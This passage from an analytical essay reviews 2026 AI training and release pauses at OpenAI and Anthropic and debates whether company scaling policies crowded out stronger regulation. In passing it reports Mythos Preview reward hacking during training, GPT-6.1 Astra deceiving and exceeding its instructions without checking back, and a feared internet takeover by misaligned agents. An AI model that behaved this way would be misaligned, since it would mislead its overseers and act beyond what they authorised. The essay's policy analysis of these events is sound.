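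Both companies then suspended some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments.

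OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in, and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It restricted how its models ran in research clusters immediately after the break-in, before it determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It then added further requirements because of the threshold, including monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The August pause is therefore hard to attribute to a scaling policy alone.

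Anthropic's pause was not connected to a capability threshold. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explained that the company had suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks, but only for unreleased models. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments remained off until staff could review them.

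Anthropic had interrupted training for similar reasons before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. These interruptions were small, but they show that a developer can stop for safety reasons before a model crosses a published threshold.

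### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

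OpenAI gave up a planned launch with this decision but could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released at the beginning of that month. Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime, with Anthropic launching Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within about two months of shelving its predecessor.

A capability threshold was probably not the reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, but Jain's complaint was about how GPT-6.1 behaved. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as part of an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The framework may still have contributed to the decision, because deceptive behaviour makes the safeguards around a model at the Critical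 threshold harder to trust. *Path to Astra* had confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra reached that threshold, which OpenAI had been unable to rule out in August.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This suggests a lasting change in how it makes release decisions, but the company sets those requirements itself and can relax them.

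### What Anthropic stopped in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed several delays. In the news, Eadicicco reported a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training. Both reports were correct, because Anthropic had taken three separate measures.

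Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation would need better security and better alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than the company had at the time. Anthropic can extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

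Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic has given no end date. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

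None of this affected models already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month it postponed training its next flagship. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) found both models still listed in December, with nothing withdrawn. Amodei wrote only that the release pause was recent, so it may have begun after 9 November, or it may have begun earlier and not applied to Fable 5.2.

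Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in previous months.

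A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, given how publicly the chief executive had announced it. The essay alone isn't enough to tell, but staff from METR and SecureBio, whom Anthropic has given employee-like access, are better placed to find out.

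### How the holds compare

No companies held anything back under a joint agreement. The two training pauses that summer overlapped, but each company announced its own pause and set its own terms.

| Hold in 2026 | Training or release | Trigger | Length | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | Release | Judgement about hacking ability, not required by the RSP | Some months, until a version with safeguards | No matching hold reported |
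| OpenAI's pause, summer | Part of training | The break-in and a possible Critical rating | Two weeks for the latest models, longer for the largest run | Anthropic also paused part of its training |
| Anthropic's pause, summer | Part of training | Incidents during tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | OpenAI also paused part of its training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Judgement about the model's behaviour | Permanent, with a successor within about two months | Anthropic released new models |
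| Anthropic's release pause, autumn | Release | Judgement that classifiers were too weak | No end date | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Training of the next model | Judgement that security and alignment were too weak | At least six weeks | No matching delay reported by early December |

A written capability threshold contributed to only one of the six decisions, OpenAI's summer pause. The other five were based on incidents or on the company's judgement at the time.

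### Calls for a limit on everyone

Before the break-in, Anthropic had already begun asking for a way to slow the industry. On 4 June it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It did not propose to pause alone, because it thought that would only change who was in the lead. It acknowledged that verification would be hard, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. On 3 June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

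After that summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Support at Google DeepMind and Meta came from employees and does not commit the companies.

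In September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since the summer, and the second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

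He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent such agreements. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

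Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the reasoning behind scaling policies, which were meant to make companies stop only when danger appeared.

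The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they train only for internal use.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
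- The government would be able to limit the pace of frontier development.

For the last of these, Amodei considered two methods. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or forbid them to train or release models above a set capability level until their safeguards had improved to match. Johnson reported that Amodei was more enthusiastic about the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause was warranted.

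If Congress enacted this if-then commitment, the United States would have something close to the compulsory test that Hubinger described in 2023. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed most of its own duty to pause, arguing that one company could not take it on alone. Asking the government to impose the duty on everyone is consistent with that argument, and is a better reply to the February critics than anything Anthropic offered at the time.

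Amodei had also changed his position on state law. In 2025 he had argued for a national transparency standard that could replace state rules. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he now favored a federal bill that mainly sets minimum requirements and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law.

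### Whether the calls ask for enough

The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June proposal an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" timed for its stock market listing, according to The Executive Brief. He had a point, since a company that offers to stop if all its competitors stop, including those abroad, gives up nothing until they agree. The criticism applies less to November, when Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

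Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for legislation. TechCrunch, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), called the promise a small step given how strongly he had warned about AI improving itself. Amodei answered that even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one.

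Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. Published thresholds were supposed to make pauses predictable and verifiable, because outsiders can check whether a company stopped when it said in advance that it would. But nobody could have predicted from a public document that OpenAI would shelve GPT-6.1 or that Anthropic would delay a training run.

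Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, viewed that company's pause more favourably. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On this view, a pause is not inadequate just because it is short. But someone has to decide what is reasonable, and in all six cases the developer did.

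In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei on state law and liability but objected to his larger strategy of keeping Anthropic at the front so that other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argued that this also draws those companies into a faster race, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so his proposals fall well short of the 2023 pause letter and the ban before Congress.

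### For and against the 2023 prediction

Several things happened much as the advocates had hoped. Two leading companies kept finished models from customers at some commercial cost, and both interrupted training. Anthropic's pretraining delay closely resembles the training pause in METR's 2023 example, since weak security for model weights was one reason for the delay. Hubinger had expected a stop to move resources from scaling into safety, and Anthropic moved more than 100 people toward safety. Anthropic also asked for legal thresholds, which fits his idea that governments would build on what companies had tried.

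The work done under scaling policies probably helped. When Astra arrived, OpenAI already had a category for Critical hacking ability and tests for it. Anthropic had spent more than a year developing classifiers under ASL-3, which gave it a way to release Fable 5 and a standard by which to judge its later classifiers inadequate. A company without such tests and safeguards might not have known it had a reason to wait.

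The evidence that the policies caused companies to hold back models is much weaker. Anthropic expressly denied that its policy was the reason it held back Mythos Preview. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, four years before the first scaling policy, so a developer does not need such a policy to hold back a model it is worried about. The summer pauses followed accidents that would have embarrassed any company, with or without a scaling policy.

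Legal and political pressure had grown too. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, and in September it threatened to recall models. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 later that month, it already had good reason to expect legal trouble, although California did not sue it over the break-in until seven weeks later. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

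Legal pressure counts only partly against the prediction, because some of the law developed from company policies. Under the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, a developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. If either company stopped partly because of this rule, then company policies led to law, which led to a pause, roughly as Hubinger had imagined. Neither company is known to have cited the Code as a reason.

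In his case for removing the pause commitment, Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist and to help its competitors raise money. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement that autumn. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption may have influenced investors. The delay was also short, whereas Karnofsky had in mind a pause that might last years. Still, a limited pause by one company was less damaging to the company than one would expect from his argument.

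He can fairly reply that Anthropic paused though it had no duty to, and that in this case the people in charge mattered more than the policy's wording. That also means the public has no assurance that Anthropic would pause again if its leaders, finances or competitors changed.

### Updated mark for pauses

As of 5 December 2026, the prediction about pauses is rated a partial success, up from a failure in the spring. The rating rests mainly on OpenAI's decision in August to suspend part of its training, which it made partly because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold and partly because of the break-in. The shelving of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's release pause show that companies will withhold models they consider unsafe, but no published threshold is known to have required either decision.

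Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to what the advocates predicted, since the company put off building a more capable model until its protections improved. It isn't a full success because no threshold in the RSP triggered it. Anthropic chose when to stop and will choose when to start again, possibly in January.

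## Whether company policies crowded out stronger rules

The California and New York legislatures voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but both states ended up with laws that mainly require companies to publish and follow their own policies. Critics of scaling policies suspect that these policies helped defeat the bans by giving governments something easier to accept. Advocates reply that the bans would have failed anyway, and that without company policies there might have been no law at all.

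### Four ways it could have happened

Crowding out could work through at least four mechanisms, and each would leave different evidence behind.

| Mechanism | How it weakens the law | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Officials decide that voluntary action is enough | Officials give company commitments as a reason not to legislate |
| Copying | Lawmakers write company practice into law and stop there | The law requires what leading companies already do, and stricter clauses disappear from earlier drafts |
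| Diversion | Advocates put money and talent into company policies instead of stricter law | Staff and grants move, and strict bills lack supporters when they need them |
| Lobbying | Companies use their policies to argue for weaker bills | Letters cite a company's policy against a clause, and lawmakers then remove it |

Crowding out is hardest to judge when a law copies company practice, because advocates such as METR and Christiano hoped lawmakers would learn from that practice. Such a law is evidence of crowding out only if lawmakers would otherwise have set stronger rules.

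### When modest self-regulation heads off a law

*RSPs are pauses done right* called voluntary commitments historically one of the most effective ways to shape regulation. Economists have also studied how companies use such commitments to prevent regulation. The best-known model is in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), and their 1998 working paper gives it in full. The model concerns pollution, but Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett meant it to apply more widely. They quote a technical director of the American appliance makers' association as saying that "the alternative to government regulation is judicious self-regulation".

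The model has three stages. In the first, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, consumers and firms both lobby, and the government sets a level of control. In the third, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules apply.

Campaigning is expensive, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. Firms can take advantage of that cost. Let U be the value to the public of a given level of control, V the level the firms adopt voluntarily, and Z the total level after a campaign. If lobbying costs the public m and organising costs it f, the public will not campaign as long as

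U(V) ≥ U(Z) − m − f.

The firms therefore only have to offer the public as much as it would gain from the law a campaign would produce, minus the cost of the campaign.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each unit of strictness is worth $1 million to the public and costs the industry $1 million. If the firms do nothing voluntarily, a campaign produces a law of strictness 6. The campaign costs the public $4 million, so the public ends up $2 million better off. The firms pay $6 million to comply and spend $1 million on lobbying.

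Now suppose the firms voluntarily adopt strictness 3, and that a campaign would then add only 4 units, for a total of 7. After paying for the campaign, the public would be left with $3 million, the same as it has without one, so it has no reason to campaign and no law passes. The firms pay $3 million instead of $7 million, and the public gains $3 million instead of $2 million, but the controls are only half as strict as the law would have been.

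This works only when campaigning is neither too cheap nor too expensive. In the example, each voluntary unit raises a campaign's final result by a third of a unit. If a campaign cost $1 million, the firms would have to adopt 7.5 units to prevent it. That is more than they would lose by fighting, so they would adopt nothing voluntarily and the law would pass. If a campaign cost $6 million or more, the public would never start one, so the firms could ignore the threat.

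Crowding out can leave everyone better off, because both sides avoid spending money on a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues prove this for cases where one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. They also find that firms can prevent a law more easily if they act together, because a firm acting alone would rather let its rivals bear the cost.

The reassuring part of this result doesn't carry over well to AI. In the model, voluntary controls are binding, for instance because a firm has built them into its factories, but a company can rewrite a scaling policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. If the firms in the example cut their controls from 3 units to 1 after the campaigners had stopped campaigning, the public would be worse off than if it had fought for the law, and would have to organise again. Safeguards against a catastrophe may also be worth little until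 they are strong enough to prevent it, in which case safeguards half as strict would give much less than half the protection.

The paper tested one part of its theory, that firms do more when the threat of regulation grows. From 1987, federal law made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. Releases of 17 chemicals that the paper describes as unregulated fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. But there are no figures from before 1987 for comparison, and the paper does not show that any state gave up a law because firms had cut their emissions.

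The chemical reports also suggest how a weak law might lead to a stronger one. They made it easier for campaigners to find out what was happening, which in the model raises the threat of regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could do the same for AI, although companies send their summaries of risks from internal use to officials, not the public.

Voluntary action may also delay a law without preventing it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad use a model to show that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay matters more for AI than for most industries, because AI models may be several generations more capable by the time a law passes.

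### Experiments on support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes change what people want from government. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists.

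Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained that companies do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

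Two other studies, published together in 2019, found that when companies changed their practices, people's support for a law could instead increase, perhaps because the changes drew attention to a problem that needed regulation. The effect depended on people's politics.

The findings are compatible because the studies were about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues studied demand for rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, while the 2019 studies were about laws that would require what the companies were already doing. If both results hold for AI, company policies should make it easier to pass a law that matches them and harder to pass one that goes well beyond them. Copying would produce the same pattern, and most of the laws that American states have passed fit it.

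This evidence is still indirect. Pollution is a familiar problem with identifiable victims, whereas the worst potential harms of AI had not happened when states wrote their laws. Several leading AI companies also had no scaling policy, which should have weakened the effect.

### Britain's postponed law

Britain is the best place to look for complacency because it hosted the first AI safety summit, obtained the first collection of company safety policies, and later promised a law on the most powerful models. On 26 October 2023, the day before the companies published those policies, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. In the same speech he announced a public institute to test models, saying that companies should not be left to assess their own.

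In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, his government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. But it would consider doing so only if it was not confident that voluntary measures would work, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. This came close to making complacency official policy, since voluntary action that looked good enough would count against a law. However, the government had never proposed a bill, so it was not dropping one.

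The Labour Party took the opposite position, promising in its manifesto for the July 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the new Labour government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not list an AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. He treated voluntary commitments as a reason to legislate, much as Christiano had predicted.

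The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. That month Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which requires the government to report on how AI developers use copyright works. But by the end of 2025 Britain still had no law that put safety duties on frontier developers, and its AI Security Institute still needed companies' consent to test their models.

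Voluntary commitments probably made it easier for Sunak's government to wait, though it had other reasons for doing so. They explain little of what happened under Labour, which had promised to replace them with law but postponed the bill under other pressures. But the commitments did reduce the drawbacks of delay, because the institute could keep testing models without a statute.

### Where the laws stopped

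The best evidence that laws copied company policies comes from the United States. Williams and Freund count both SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws built on company frameworks. Karnofsky reported in February 2026 that, in his experience of policy discussions, it was much easier to require what AI developers already did than what nobody yet did. He said the officials involved cared enormously about whether a practice was feasible without slowing the industry down too much. Company policies can therefore make stricter laws possible, but lawmakers are also likely to require no more than companies already do.

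New York's RAISE Act is an example of how company policies can displace a stronger rule. California had already written company practice into law, and that law gave Governor Hochul a ready alternative when she negotiated the release ban out of the New York bill. Without California's law, she might have accepted more of the bill, but she might also have vetoed all of it.

The idea that lawmakers copied company policies fits California's history less well. Newsom did not base his veto of SB 1047, the stronger bill, on company policies, and SB 53 cannot have displaced that bill because it came later. The veto is better evidence that Newsom would not accept a duty of care than that company policies had made one seem unnecessary.

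Illinois, with its audits, and the European Union both went beyond company practice, but mostly on checking what a company does. Neither Measure 4.2 of the EU Code nor any state law goes further than the strictest company promises of 2025 on when a developer must stop.

Lobbying weakened some of these laws, but companies seldom cited their scaling policies as an argument against them. OpenAI came closest in August 2025, when it asked California to accept other voluntary commitments, such as signing the EU Code, in place of the state's own rules. In the SB 1047 campaign, it was mainly the bill's supporters who cited company policies.

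A clearer example of this mechanism comes from the chemical industry. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide had pointed to Responsible Care, an industry programme, as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. No AI company is known to have defeated a clause in a bill in this way.

### Where the safety community put its effort

Some critics think company policies had already crowded out stronger rules before any bill reached a governor. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued this in a February 2026 comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), an essay defending Anthropic's new policy. Habryka recalled that in 2023 people worried about AI had to choose between two strategies. One was to persuade governments that progress was already too fast and should be slowed directly, for example by limiting the computing power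 used for training. The other was to seek conditional commitments, which sceptics could accept because nothing would happen until a model proved dangerous.

Habryka estimated that around 60 per cent of the community's talent and funding moved to plans based on conditional commitments. By his account, groups such as METR and Apollo Research developed tests for when the commitments would apply, while people in companies and governments worked on what the commitments would require. He thought this was a huge waste because it produced no clear tests and no real commitments.

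Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He agreed that there was far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. Governments had used computing thresholds to decide who must file reports, not to stop anyone from training a model.

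He also disputed Habryka's account of the history. He said that interest in testing models for dangerous abilities came before if-then commitments and attracted more resources, and that the testing had other uses. He thought most people working on AI safety worked on neither testing nor if-then commitments.

Habryka answered that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He used "direct regulation" to mean measures that would begin to slow companies immediately, such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips or a moratorium on new data centres. He pointed to SB 1047's liability rules and to Senator Bernie Sanders's support for a data centre moratorium. His main regret was that people in AI policy had spent 2024 and 2025 on tests and company policies when they could have been explaining the danger of extinction directly to policymakers.

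Karnofsky thought this compared a broad category with a narrow one. He thought a comparison between laws explicitly meant to slow AI and laws built around scaling policies would show that the first kind had made no progress, while SB 53 and the EU Code had significant elements of the second.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify laws. Habryka counted SB 1047 as direct regulation because it made developers liable. But it also required a safety protocol modelled on company policies, and Wiener presented it as a way to enforce companies' promises. So the bill closest to what Habryka wanted drew partly on the strategy he thought had displaced such laws. He also overstated his case when he said that no company or country had signed up to if-then commitments. Sixteen companies did so at Seoul, and Measure 4.2 makes further development conditional on acceptable risk.

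The figures on talent are just as uncertain. Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had centred on the RSP, but lowered his estimate to about 15 to 20 per cent after Karnofsky objected. He also believed that nearly half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic. On those numbers, Anthropic's work on its RSP took up at most about a tenth of the field's talent, so most of his 60 per cent would have to come from elsewhere.

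METR's founder, Beth Barnes, denied that her organisation had taken many people from other safety work. She thought only two or three current employees had been working full-time on technical safety before joining. Another commenter named 14 staff who had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably otherwise be working on something related. Barnes answered that most of them had been students, grant-makers or policy staff, or had never had a full-time job in technical safety. Her reply is weaker than it seems, because the people diverted from lobbying would mainly be those with policy and communication skills, which Habryka considered more valuable than further technical work.

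Even if he is right about how much effort moved, people who worked on company policies might not otherwise have campaigned for stricter laws. One supporter of conditional pauses responded to an earlier version of this complaint by saying that only a handful of people worked on such frameworks at first, and that most of them would otherwise have worked on testing or other projects. The legislatures also passed both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. More campaigners might have changed a governor's mind, but no particular bill clearly failed because people were working on company policies instead.

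The policies may also have reassured people who would otherwise have opposed the companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that many people worried about AI had seen RSPs as a compromise, accepting that companies could go ahead for now because the companies had promised to stop later. This resembles what Malhotra and colleagues found among environmental activists. If this reaction was widespread, scaling policies somewhat weakened the push for stricter rules even where nobody changed jobs.

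The February exchange came too early to settle the question. By autumn, Sanders and Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and a Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models. These proposals fit Habryka's view that support takes time to build, but they followed the summer's break-ins, which probably did more to prompt them than any campaign did. Congress had passed neither by early December, so Karnofsky's claim that direct limits had got nowhere was still true of the law, although lawmakers were now debating such limits.

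### What Hubinger conceded

In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that people should now "downweight the theory of change of RSPs", meaning that they should have less confidence in how the policies were supposed to reduce risk. That theory had always depended heavily on turning the policies into regulation, which he now considered "extremely unlikely". He thought version 3 of the RSP relied on transparency instead. Mowshowitz, who named Hubinger in his account of the dispute, welcomed the admission.

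Hubinger's concession is important because he had set out the most ambitious version of the plan, but it concerns only whether the plan would succeed. He did not say that company policies had made regulation less likely, and the plan's failure alone would not show that they had.

He may also have given up too soon. Nine months later Amodei called for legal limits close to those in Hubinger's original plan. The limits were only a proposal in early December, but they no longer seemed "extremely unlikely" with a leading developer asking for them.

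Karnofsky considered two conclusions that regulators might draw from Anthropic's retreat. One was that the companies' talk about safety was empty and not worth building policy around. The other was that companies could not keep the risk low without regulation. He thought both were mostly true. If regulators drew the second, a broken voluntary promise could help bring about a stronger law rather than crowd one out.

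### The missing comparison

Comparing jurisdictions cannot show what governments would have done without company policies, because the same companies operate in all of them under the same policies. Britain, California and the European Union ended up with very different laws, and local politics must explain much of the difference. But the comparison would not reveal any effect that the scaling policies had in all three.

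Timing can make the policies' effect on regulation look better or worse than it was. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms regulate themselves more when the threat of law is greater, so new company policies and new bills would tend to appear together even if neither caused the other, which would make the policies look helpful. Karnofsky noted that RSPs arrived when the prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak", just before the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order. Those prospects would probably have declined even without RSPs, but because the decline would come after RSPs arrived, it makes them look harmful. A critic can answer that the peak was the worst possible time to offer governments a milder alternative.

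A stricter rule might also have been short-lived. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky said he would oppose a pause imposed by executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn. Biden's reporting rule, which was much milder than a pause, lasted fifteen months. Karnofsky also feared that computing hardware and methods would keep improving during a badly designed pause, making progress much faster once the pause ended. A stronger law passed in 2023 might therefore have done less good than its supporters imagine, though a statute would have been harder to revoke than an executive order.

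### Mark for crowding out

As of early December 2026, the prediction that company policies would not crowd out stronger rules looks partly right. Lawmakers in Europe and three American states built on the policies, and no government is known to have dropped a specific rule because companies already had them. But there is real evidence that lawmakers copied company practice. The laws match it most closely on the duty to stop, where a stronger rule would have mattered most, and in New York a law based on that practice helped a governor bargain away a ban.

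The mark would drop to a fail if Congress passed a law like the House draft of June 2026, because a law based largely on what companies already do would directly block stronger state laws.
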